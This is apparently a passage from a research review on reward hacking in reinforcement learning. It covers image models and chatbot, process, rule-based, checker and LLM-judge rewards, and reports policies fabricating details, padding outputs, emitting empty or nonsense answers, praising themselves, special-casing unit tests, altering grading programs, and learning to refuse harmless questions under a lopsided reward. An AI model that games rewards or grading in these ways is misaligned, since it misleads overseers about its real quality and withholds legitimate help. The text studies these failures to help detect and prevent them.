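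### The same reward in another image model

If HPS causes the saturated colour, the same effect should appear when a different model is trained on HPS. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the open image model FLUX.1-dev on HPS and, separately, on UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores pictures. Both runs used the same 5,000 prompts. The reward kept rising in both runs, but under HPS image quality collapsed at around step 160 with severe oversaturation, and under UnifiedReward the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

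The two rewards also had different effects on what the pictures contained. On the benchmark T2I-CompBench, HPS training raised the scores for shape and texture by about 3 points each and lowered those for two-dimensional layout, depth and number of objects by 5 to 6 points. UnifiedReward training raised shape and texture by more and left the other three roughly unchanged. The HPS results agree with those from Janus-Pro, although the two models generate images by different methods. One exception is the score for object position on another benchmark, GenEval, which improved slightly under HPS training.

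Three quality scores not used in training (ImageReward, PickScore and Aesthetic Score) rose under both rewards. A developer who relied on these scores would have missed the oversaturation and darkness that people could see.

Wang, Li and colleagues blame part of the damage on GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of outputs, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group's images score nearly the same, the division turns trivial gaps into large ones. To test this, the researchers kept UnifiedReward but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beat. The dark drift became much weaker, and the benchmark scores rose slightly.

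Using win rates instead of scores limits the influence of outliers. If seven images score from 3.101 to 3.107 and an eighth scores 3.140, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.6 when GRPO uses scores and 1.5 when it uses win rates. The typical update does not get smaller, because GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation. The experiment shows that a failure signature depends on how the training algorithm uses a reward as well as on the reward itself.

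A later version of the preference model, HPSv3, still favours attractive pictures even when they ignore the prompt. In an example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), HPSv3 scored a colour picture above a black-and-white one, although the prompt specified black and white. Training on HPSv3 passed this bias on to the policy.

### Two reward models with equal accuracy

The image rewards unsurprisingly damage different things, since they differ in purpose. Wang, Du and colleagues ran a stricter test with two reward models that have the same purpose and accuracy. One came from the Qwen3 family of language models and the other from Llama 3.2. The policies came from the same two families and had 1 to 2 billion parameters. They trained each policy on each reward in three separate runs.

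When trained on 20,000 comparisons, the Qwen reward models averaged 86.6 percent accuracy and the Llama ones 79.7 percent. To match them, the researchers cut the Qwen data to 3,000 comparisons and chose one reward model from each family for the training runs, both with 79.8 percent accuracy. This rules out accuracy as an explanation for any difference between the runs, but the smaller Qwen dataset could explain it. The experiment can therefore show that two equally accurate rewards fail differently, but with unequal training data and only one reward model per family, it can't attribute the difference to Qwen or Llama.

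The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models. Both it and the proxy need a common unit, so the researchers measured each in standard deviations over the outputs of the starting policies. They call the gap between the two normalized scores rent:

rent = proxy score − gold score

The capture index is the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward does not match:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

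If the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.4. It is 0 when the gold score rises as much as the proxy and above 1 when the gold score falls. At the end of training, the index for the Qwen policies was 0.41 with the Qwen reward and 0.43 with the other reward. For the Llama policies, it was 0.61 with the Qwen reward and 0.66 with the other.

Part of the unmatched gain is regression to the mean. Each proxy had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward. If that relation were linear and stayed the same during training, each standard deviation of proxy gain would bring 0.71 standard deviations of gold gain, and the index would be 0.29 even without exploitation. This baseline is only rough, since the index in the first run of the Qwen policy on the Qwen reward was 0.07 at step 50 and rose to 0.39 at step 600. But it suggests that more of the unmatched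 gain in the Llama policies came from exploitation.

Changing the policy moved the index by about 20 points, compared with at most 5 for changing the reward. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the policy's effect to the Llama policy's weaker start, which left less real quality to gain from training. The reward's small effect is consistent with the guess by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that equally accurate reward models are equally robust to optimization. In best-of-64 selection, increasing the reward's training data from 5,000 to 80,000 comparisons lowered the average index from 0.42 to 0.17. A reward model also scored answers from its own model family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high, but this constant bonus did not make the reward easier to exploit.

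### Deleting one behaviour at a time

To find out which behaviours made up the gap, Wang, Du and colleagues first looked for pairs of answers with nearly equal gold scores and very different proxy scores. A language model described how the answers in 228 such pairs differed, and clustering these descriptions produced a list of candidates. The researchers then wrote eight rules that each delete one behaviour, such as formatting, closing summaries, disclaimers or lists of outside resources, and leave the rest of the text word for word. Both rewards scored the edited answers again. A behaviour's share is

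share = (average fall in the gap after deletion) / (average growth of the gap during training)

If training widened the gap by 1 standard deviation, and stripping the formatting narrows it by 0.35, formatting accounts for 35 percent.

That figure is for the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward. It was 8 percent for the Llama policy trained on the same reward, and at most 4 percent for either policy under the Llama reward. Lists of outside resources accounted for about 5 percent under the Llama reward. Formatting is therefore a weakness of the Qwen reward that only one of the two policies exploited heavily.

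When a test is run also matters. At step 100 in the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward, formatting had a share of −20 percent, meaning it raised the gold score more than the proxy score. A deletion test on those early answers would have found formatting harmless. Best-of-n selection from the starting policy's answers also showed no gap from formatting.

The eight rules together explain 30 percent of the gap for the Qwen policy on the Qwen reward and 6 to 12 percent in the other three combinations. Wang, Du and colleagues estimated the effect of length separately, by comparing answers of different lengths to the same prompt at the same stage of training, and attributed 14 to 30 percent of the gap to it. The share was largest for the Qwen policy on the Llama reward, whose answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens on average. Length and formatting overlap, so the two estimates can't be added,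 but together they cover at most about half of the gap. The rest must come from things no simple rule can delete, such as claims of knowledge in an answer.

### Inventing and deflecting

Wang, Du and colleagues asked each policy 300 factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist. The honest answer to a question about an invented item is that the policy can't verify it. A language model labelled the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline case.

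| Policy | Trained on | Correct, real questions | No answer, real questions | Invented details, nonexistent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | no reward yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen reward | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama reward | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | no reward yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen reward | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama reward | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The rewards led to starkly different behavior in both policies, but most of the fabrication under the Qwen reward was there before training. Training on that reward added 14 percentage points to the fabrication rate of the Qwen policy and 5 to that of the Llama policy, which already invented details in 95 percent of probes. Training on the Llama reward changed behavior more. Policies trained on it typically responded to factual questions by explaining how to look up the answer, and the Llama policy almost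 stopped answering altogether. This sharply reduced fabrication, so the Llama reward improved one aspect of honesty while making the chatbot nearly useless for factual questions.

Scores on the starting policies' answers only partly predicted the effects of training. The Qwen reward scored invented specifics 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty in the two policies' answers, and both policies invented more after training on it. The Llama reward showed no difference on the Qwen policy's answers, but it scored invented specifics 0.56 standard deviations higher on the Llama policy's answers. That gap suggested the Llama policy would keep fabricating, but it did the opposite.

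Two things could explain the miss. The Llama policy had invented details in 95 percent of its answers, which left at most 15 of the 300 to compare with the rest. The comparison also covered only inventing details and admitting uncertainty, while training led to a third response, offering advice on where to look, which may have scored higher than both.

Sycophancy, by contrast, changed little during training. When a user suggested a wrong answer, policies often adopted it. Answers that did so scored 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower on the gold reward than answers that did not, but neither proxy scored the two groups much differently. Training shifted the rate of sycophancy by at most 9 points, although the Llama policy on the Llama reward gave too few definite answers for a reliable estimate. The image artifacts similarly persisted under a reward that did not distinguish images with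 them from images without them.

The average gold score shows none of this. It flattened out without collapsing, even in policies that had stopped answering factual questions. The gold models do score fabrication well below honest uncertainty, but few evaluation prompts contained false premises or unanswerable questions, so these behaviours had little effect on the average. As a general measure of quality, the gold reward is reasonably solid. Two judges from an unrelated model family agreed with it on 85 and 86 percent of pairs, and it does not simply favour length, since the shorter answer won 56 percent of its preference pairs. But all of these evaluators are models, and their agreement can't rule out shared errors.

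Using small policies probably exaggerates the conflict between specifics and honesty. A model that answers only about 40 percent of factual questions correctly has few true details to give, so a reward for confident specifics mostly selects for confident mistakes. The same reward might do less damage, or different damage, in a policy that knows more.

### Rewards that grade each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers must combine these scores into one reward. The formula they use creates its own incentives. For example, suppose a solution has a hard step that scores 0.6 and an easy step that scores 1. Splitting the easy step into four steps that each score 1 raises the average from 0.80 to 0.92 and the sum from 1.6 to 4.6, while the minimum stays at 0.6.

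Policies can exploit the way a reward is calculated from step scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40 percent of its weight to the average step score. Under this reward, a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later, with simple additions spread over several lines. In *Stop Summation* (2025), summing the step scores led to long stretches of thinking without solving. Another setting penalized extra steps, and the policy learned to write everything as a single very long step. Testing the step scores alone would not reveal these failures, because they come from the calculation.

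*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that used the same arithmetic and were built on the same language model from the same set of solutions. One learned from human labels marking the first wrong step. The other learned, without human labels, from the language model's own probabilities that each step was correct. When each picked the best of eight answers, accuracy averaged 60.0 percent with the human-labelled model and 60.1 percent with the unlabelled one. This matches the two models only weakly, because all ten process reward models in the comparison, including these two, scored between 60.0 and 60.8 percent.

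A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained on the human-labelled reward collapsed around iteration 30 and began returning empty or nearly empty replies, which scored about 0.65. The same model trained on the unlabelled reward collapsed around iteration 100. It began to stop after one sensible opening step, such as restating an equation as two cases, and these replies scored 0.94 to 0.99. The training reward approximates the minimum of the step scores, which helps explain both results, because a reply with few steps has few chances to receive a low score.

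The two reward models differed in both their labels and their training method. To separate these causes, Gadetsky and colleagues used the ordinary supervised method to train another reward model on labels that the unlabelled model had produced. With this model, the policy no longer gave empty replies and instead put a complete solution into one long step. This has the same one-step form as stopping after the first line but is much less harmful. The labels therefore seem to largely determine the type of failure. Few other experiments change one part of a reward model and observe how the policy's failure changes, though this one used only one relabelled model.

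The results also depended on the starting policy. Two Qwen policies specialized in mathematics completed training on the unlabelled reward with no sign of exploitation. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended about 4 points more accurate than when it trained on correct final answers. On the human-labelled reward, the larger policy collapsed within 50 iterations and the smaller one after several hundred. Adding final-answer checks for a tenth of the data did not prevent these collapses.

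In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found an even wider contrast when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With a process reward model from Skywork, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong reasoning. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 percent. With a process reward model from Qwen, the policy learned to write only one sentence, announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and earned a reward of 1.0.

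Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the Skywork gain was style by rephrasing the trained policy's solutions while keeping their mathematical content. The average reward dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so wording accounted for 43 percent of the gain. The other 57 percent remained after rephrasing, but it did not come from correct mathematics either. The two reward models differ in size, purpose and formula. Skywork's model estimates the chance of eventual success and uses the last step's score, while Qwen's model is meant to locate the first error and uses the lowest step score. The contrast is therefore much less controlled than Gadetsky and colleagues' comparison. The policy was also too weak to solve the problems, so there were almost no correct solutions to reinforce.

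Rewards can also differ in when they fail. Two of the language-model graders in *ScalePRM* examined the steps of a solution, and both reached a perfect training reward within 50 to 100 training steps. Another, which judged the outcome, rose smoothly until step 400 and then collapsed. In the exploit that *ScalePRM* describes, the policy attempted its problem and then appended another problem that was already solved, and the grader awarded full marks. A test run that ended at step 300 would have made the outcome grader look safe.

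Reward models that share their data and design may not differ enough to expose one another's errors. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) covers agents that complete tasks over many actions. With a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the process reward kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers also trained several reward models on different parts of the data. Diverging scores could have warned of the problem, but all the scores rose together.

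## Training on rules, metrics and answer checkers

Researchers discovered the failures of learned rewards such as HPS by training policies against them. With a rule-based reward, a developer can instead read the program and look for changes that would raise the score without improving the output. For several published rewards, simple arithmetic on the formula is enough to predict the direction of the failure, but it is much less useful for predicting how far a policy will go or whether it will find the flaw at all.

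### Why over-listing pays

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. Developers usually train them with a rule that gives a reward of 1 if the choice matches the human label. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found flawed critiques behind 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44 percent of those of a smaller model trained for judging. They therefore added a reward for critiques that made the same points as a human reviewer, and at first measured the overlap by recall.

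Recall is the share of the human's points that the model also makes. Precision is the share of the model's points that match one of the human's. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If every match pairs one point with one point, this simplifies to 2m / (k + n), where m is the number of matches, k the number of points the model makes and n the number the human makes. Suppose the human made four points:

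| Critique | Points made | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Long | 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The long critique doubles the recall, although two thirds of its points match nothing. An extra point can raise recall but never lower it, so the best way to maximize recall is to list everything. The model trained on recall did write far too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse as its reward rose.

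A wrong addition lowers F1, but not heavily. Adding a point with probability p of matching changes the expected score from 2m / (k + n) to 2(m + p) / (k + n + 1). The expected score rises when p is greater than m / (k + n), which is half the current F1. Any extra point with more than a 29 percent chance of matching would therefore raise the expected score of the short critique above, so F1 also rewards some guesses that are probably wrong.

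Recall had done better than F1 in a test on fixed outputs. The researchers labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each with the human's full critique. Recall matched the labels in 46 cases and F1 in 42.

After the switch to F1, the model repeated identical critiques late in long runs. Its responses became very long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct choices fell. Repetition shouldn't raise F1, because a set of points contains each point only once, but the language model that did the matching, GPT-5 mini, may have credited every copy. Suppose the human and the model each make four points, and two match. F1 is then 0.5, and the critique earns nothing, because the reward requires more than 0.5. If the model repeats one matching point and the copy counts, precision rises to 0.6 and F1 to about 0.55, which earns the full reward.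 The runs also used a second network to predict the reward where no human critique existed, and the model may have exploited that network instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues responded by instructing GPT-5 mini to check for repetition before matching.

### Synonyms that cost nothing

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions a person shows in a video, with no fixed vocabulary. Their metric reduces each word to its base form, merges synonyms, and then replaces each word with its broad category on an emotion wheel, a chart that groups specific emotions under broad ones. It computes F1 on the resulting sets and averages the scores over five wheels.

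If the correct labels are "happy" and "surprised", the answer "happy" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Adding "joyful", "cheerful" and "delighted" doesn't change the score, because all four words fall into one category. Adding "amazed" would raise F1 to 1, and adding "angry" would lower it to 0.5. Adding a word from a new category therefore raises the expected F1 if the word has more than a one in three chance of being right. The trained model produced long lists full of redundant emotion words.

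Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by a penalty whenever the answer had more words (a) than the reference (b):

| Penalty | Multiplier for 8 words against 2 | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| log b / log a | 0.33 | 68.05 |
| b / a | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (a − b + 1) | 0.14 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the long lists, though the strictest also made the reward decline during training. The unpenalized model's small lead is hard to interpret, because the benchmark uses the same kind of metric and also ignores synonyms. The logarithmic penalty, which the researchers describe as the mildest, has a flaw that can be seen from its formula. If the reference has one word, log b is 0, so any longer answer gets zero reward. Training on many such examples would strongly push a model toward naming a single emotion.

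### An earlier case in speech enhancement

Speech engineers had already run into the same problem with PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a metric that estimates how good a processed recording sounds by comparing it with a clean one. Engineers often use PESQ both to train and to evaluate speech enhancement models, which remove noise from recordings. *The PESQetarian* (2024) trained models for PESQ alone. PESQ was not designed for such models, and optimizing it can introduce artificial distortions that it does not penalize.

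In practice, developers usually combine PESQ with losses that measure the distance from the clean recording. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026) studied such combinations, using the PESQ losses of two existing systems. It points out that even a mixed loss should raise PESQ, so the metric can no longer fairly compare a system trained on it with one that wasn't. The distance losses may still limit the distortions.

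### Rewards for format, refusal and keywords

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a series of reward rules that took more and more of the correct answer into account, and used them to train Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text as input. In one experiment on questions about charts, where the rule scored only the format of the response, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Accuracy gained 0.172 per unit of reward, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 under rules that also checked the answer. These ratios depend on each reward's scale and starting value, but the smaller accuracy gain follows from the rule, since a response's format score is the same whether or not the model read the chart correctly.

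Most of the study concerns safety. The model sees a picture and a question, and should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The simplest rule detects refusals by their wording and pays as follows:

| Question | Refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

Refusing a risky question scores 6 points more than answering it, while answering a harmless one scores only 3 points more than refusing it. A model therefore scores best by refusing unless it is more than two thirds sure that the question is harmless. The main training set had 415 harmless questions and 234 risky ones. Refusing all of them would average +0.12 points and answering all of them −0.12, although nearly two thirds were harmless. A small penalty per word further favors short refusals.

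The models learned to refuse too often. Yao and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the gold reward, which they call an oracle. It classified 42.6 percent of the smallest model's outputs as reward hacking, and the share rose to 48.1 percent when training and evaluation included ambiguous questions.

The oracle also scored each output from 0 to 10, next to the output of the same model before reinforcement learning. The average difference is what the study calls the reward-oracle gap:

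reward-oracle gap = average of (score after − score before)

Despite its name, the gap does not include the training reward in its formula, and a negative value means only that the outputs' oracle scores fell on average. The gap was −0.98 for the smallest model under the refusal rule. When the rule also gave credit for words that appear in a reference answer, the gap was positive at all four model sizes. Because the gap is an average, it can be positive even when many outputs get worse. The largest model had a gap of +0.22 under this second rule, but 26.4 percent of its outputs were worse than before.

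To separate new failures from old ones, Yao and colleagues measured the share of hacking among only those outputs that the training reward scored higher than the earlier model's output. In several settings this share exceeded the overall hacking rate, so the gains in reward went disproportionately to bad outputs.

The study distinguishes three types of failure, and each can be traced to a term in a formula:

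- **Decision hacking** is choosing the wrong action, such as refusing a harmless question, because the payoffs are lopsided.
- **Evidence hacking** is naming objects in the picture without using them. One rule paid for mentioning items from a prepared list, which averaged 19 per image. The payment grew with the square root of the share mentioned, so naming one item of 19 earned 23 percent of the maximum.
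- **Reward-form hacking** is repeating a template whatever the input. A stress test paid 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and deducted 1 from most other responses.

Adding the reward for objects raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. For the smallest model, that is only about seven more outputs in an evaluation set of 320, but the rate rose at all four sizes. In the chart task, a language model checked whether the response actually used the image, and hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. This is limited evidence because the same model provided the training reward and judged the final outputs, so the policy may have learned what that model accepts.

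Under the same formula, the hacking rate varied with the training algorithm and the model. Under the stress-test rule, it was 48 to 53 percent with the GRPO algorithm and 67 to 68 percent with RLOO, a related algorithm. With a third algorithm, DAPO, it was 67.2 percent for the smallest model and 45.5 percent for one with 8 billion parameters.

### Answer checkers that reject too much

In mathematics, a checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative rejects a correct answer, and a false positive accepts a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. One of them, by Cai and colleagues, measured a rule-based checker and a language model on the same benchmark, MATH-500:

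| Checker | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

If errors are random, a correct answer receives an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer receives an average reward equal to the false positive rate. The difference between these averages is the signal that training can use, which is 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model.

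Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers recognized only 86 percent of correct answers on average, 78 percent on a harder dataset and less than 60 percent in general science. They typically failed to match answers such as "180 minutes" and "3 hours", or 0.5π and 90°. They also missed more of the correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. *TinyV* (2025) found that most wrong rejections were caused by ordinary language in the answer or the reference. According to Gupta and Joshi, its audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5 percent were correct.

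False negatives mostly slow learning and lower the final result. Repairing them raised accuracy from 51.82 to 54.46 in the *TinyV* experiments. False negatives can also change a policy's style, because it learns to write answers in the notation the checker accepts. This is usually harmless and easy to foresee.

A developer who wants to foresee a checker's failures has to read the whole checker, including how it finds the final answer in the text. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Xin in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same set of rewritten correct answers. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of 0.01 percent would produce this flaw, which would be serious in number theory but irrelevant in many physics problems.

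### Model-based checkers under training

A language model can recognize equivalent answers that no rule covers. Huang and colleagues used one to recheck answers that the rules rejected. This raised average accuracy after training from 55.0 to 57.3 percent, but training took 25.7 percent longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify.

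Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the checker on labelled examples. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but it worked less well as a reward. At around step 450, the training reward rose sharply, while scores from GPT-4o, the oracle in this experiment, showed no similar rise and later fell steeply. The policy had begun to submit single characters or long stretches of meaningless text, which the checker accepted. The best accuracy before the collapse was 55.6 percent, lower than with the original checker.

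Huang and colleagues next tested many checkers on 13 kinds of nonsense answer. The original checker accepted more than 20 percent of the answers in several categories, yet the policy never exploited this flaw. They suspect that their policies were too weak to find it. xVerify, which gives a direct verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted about 1 percent or less in the categories they highlight. When they trained a policy against xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout training.

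Rules tend to wrongly reject good answers and language models tend to wrongly accept bad ones, but Gupta and Joshi warn that this doesn't always hold. One learned reward model accepted only 2.0 percent of bad answers and rejected 39.2 percent of good ones. They think the error rate matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. That would explain why a fairly small improvement in accuracy did not protect the fine-tuned checker.

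### Unit tests

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected outputs. Unlike answer checkers, they mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because a wrong program can still produce the right outputs for a few inputs. The studies in Gupta and Joshi's review measured this in several ways. Using 80 times as many tests for the coding benchmark HumanEval lowered pass rates by up to 28.9 percent. On another benchmark, MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3 percent of the programs that an extended set rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those accepted programs were wrong. Rajan searched for incorrect fixes that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and found one for 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks.

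These figures show how much room the tests leave, but not how often a policy uses it. The main concern is special-casing, in which a program handles the tested inputs without solving the general problem. The closest rate in the review comes from logic puzzles, where Helff and colleagues found that models trained with this kind of checker listed the expected labels instead of finding the underlying rule. One model did this on up to 74 percent of hard tasks. Thaman found that 13 leading models exploited script-based graders in 0 to 22.3 percent of agent tasks.

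Weak tests do not always teach a policy to exploit them. When Zhang trained a model on MBPP's original tests, the tests' flaws inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. The outcome can be much worse if the policy can alter the grading program. In one such environment built by Wu and Tang, a small model cheated in 99.9 percent of attempts and solved 1.2 percent of the problems. But in another, by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models given the same opportunity learned to cheat.

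### How much a formula reveals

Most of these explanations came after the failures appeared. Lian and colleagues noticed the long lists, then traced them to the treatment of synonyms, and Wang, Wang and colleagues abandoned recall only after trying it. Yao and colleagues, however, deliberately built lopsided rewards and got the excessive refusals they expected. Their result is better evidence that a rule's failure can be predicted, but they had chosen a flaw that was easy to exploit.

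A formula can also mislead a reader who ignores the policy. A random reward is unrelated to every feature of an answer, so by the covariance law it should have no systematic effect. Yet Shao and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations, none of which can be detected by examining the reward: a side effect of the training algorithm, test problems that the model had already seen, and the strength of the model.

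For a learned reward, even the direction of the failure is hard to predict, and repeated runs can end differently. When Li, Wu and Liu trained policies against a language model that gave yes-or-no verdicts, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained a model to predict how software responds to an agent's actions, and a language model graded the predictions. The trained model learned to insert praise for its own output. The team's countermeasures included a rule-based check, which praise cannot influence.

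The two kinds of reward also differ in how reliably they can be repaired. Lian and colleagues stopped the long lists by adding one factor to the formula, and anyone can calculate its effect on a list of a given length. Li, Wu and Liu retrained their judge on the strings it had wrongly accepted. This prevented the collapses in their experiments, but a new search then found other strings that the retrained judges accepted in 8.75 to 31 percent of cases.

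## Planting known flaws and forecasting the result

Training on existing rewards can show that two rewards fail differently, but it rarely shows why. The two chatbot reward models that Wang, Du and colleagues compared, for example, differed in their underlying language model, their training data and probably many preferences that nobody measured. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by planting the flaw. She copies a reward, adds a bonus for self-praise to the copy, and trains the same policy on each version. If self-praise increases only under the altered copy, and by more than the usual variation between repeated runs, the bonus caused it.

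Planting a flaw also makes exploitation easier to measure. With a real LLM judge, researchers can't observe the true quality of an answer, so a rising score may mean better answers or just answers that suit the judge's biases. They also don't know when the exploitation began. With a planted flaw, they can use the unaltered score as a reference and count the behaviour the flaw rewards.

### A judge with one known weakness

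Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in an LLM judge. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge grades each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, and another checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature. The training reward is

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. An answer that deserves half marks but has the feature earns as much as a perfect answer without it.

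The features were particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format. For example, one version rewarded the word "empower", another rewarded closings such as "feel free to ask", and another rewarded a three-part structure. The researchers planted one feature per run and trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions with detailed constraints) and HealthBench (health questions).

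They counted hacking as having started when the average training reward exceeded the clean score by about 0.1 and the feature appeared in at least 15 to 30 percent of the top-scoring answers, depending on the threshold. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common starting step. The choice of thresholds mattered most for format on VerInstruct, where the starting step ranged from 301 to 443.

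| Planted feature | Dataset | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Tone | VerInstruct | never | not reported |
| Format | HealthBench | never | not reported |

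Two of the eight planted flaws produced no hacking during training, although the bonus was worth half of full marks. The tone bonus produced hacking fastest on HealthBench but produced none on VerInstruct, so even a large flaw in a reward doesn't guarantee a failure signature. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare. A bonus has no influence until some answers to a prompt have the feature and others don't, and few answers to a constrained writing task end with good wishes, just as few medical answers follow a rigid template. Longer training might have led to hacking in both cases, but nobody has tested this.

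### Why some flaws take longer to find

The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly a feature is associated with real success (a clean score above 0.5) during the first 60 steps, before any hacking.

odds ratio = (odds of the feature among successful answers) / (odds of the feature among failed answers)

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. With a ratio of 0.53, if 20 percent of failed answers praised themselves, about 12 percent of successful answers would too. The flaws with the lowest ratios appeared last, and the rank correlation between ratio and starting step across the six runs is −0.83. If the order were random, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would occur about 6 percent of the time.

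The covariance law gives a reason to expect such a pattern. If a share q of the answers to a prompt has the feature, the pressure on the feature is

Cov(b, reward) = Cov(b, clean score) + 0.5 × q × (1 − q)

When the feature tends to accompany failure, the first term is negative and offsets part of the bonus. The second term depends on how common the feature is, which the odds ratio does not measure. The bonus contributes 0.08 at q = 20 percent but only 0.005 at 1 percent. A rare feature may therefore increase slowly at first, whatever its odds ratio.

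The researchers' checks weaken the odds-ratio explanation. They repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that flaws with lower ratios took longer to appear. But in both repetitions, format on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87) and still appeared more than 180 steps later. Most of the pattern in the table comes from the two self-praise runs, so something else about self-praise could explain it.

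Once hacking had started, format also spread unusually slowly. On HealthBench, the rewarded words went from 20 to 60 percent of answers in 18 steps, while the rewarded format on VerInstruct took 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent. A larger bonus made hacking start earlier in both settings but did not make the format spread faster. To find out why, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature. It succeeded in 100 percent of 300 attempts for words, 98.7 percent for tone, 95 percent for self-praise and only 66 percent for format. Anyone can run this test before training, but one slow case is weak evidence that features a model struggles to produce on request generally spread more slowly.

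### What the planted flaws cost

On benchmarks close to the training task, every hacked model did worse than the model trained on the clean score alone:

| Training reward | IFBench, after VerInstruct training | HealthBench, after HealthBench training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With bonus for words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With bonus for format | 27.3 | no hacking |
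| With bonus for tone | no hacking | 43.2 |
| With bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage on both datasets. On HealthBench, the word and tone bonuses cancelled part of the gain from training but left the models slightly better than at the start. A developer who compared those models only with the starting model would have seen an improvement and missed the flaw.

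General benchmarks showed the damage less reliably. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained on the clean score. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's own judge rated the hacked style more highly.

The clean score excludes the planted bonus, but it still comes from an LLM judge with its own biases. When two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, about a fifth of the bonus. Each planted flaw added a fixed bonus for one easily recognized feature. Natural biases are usually weaker and mixed together, so these starting times are weak evidence of how soon a real judge's flaws would surface.

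### Changing prices one at a time

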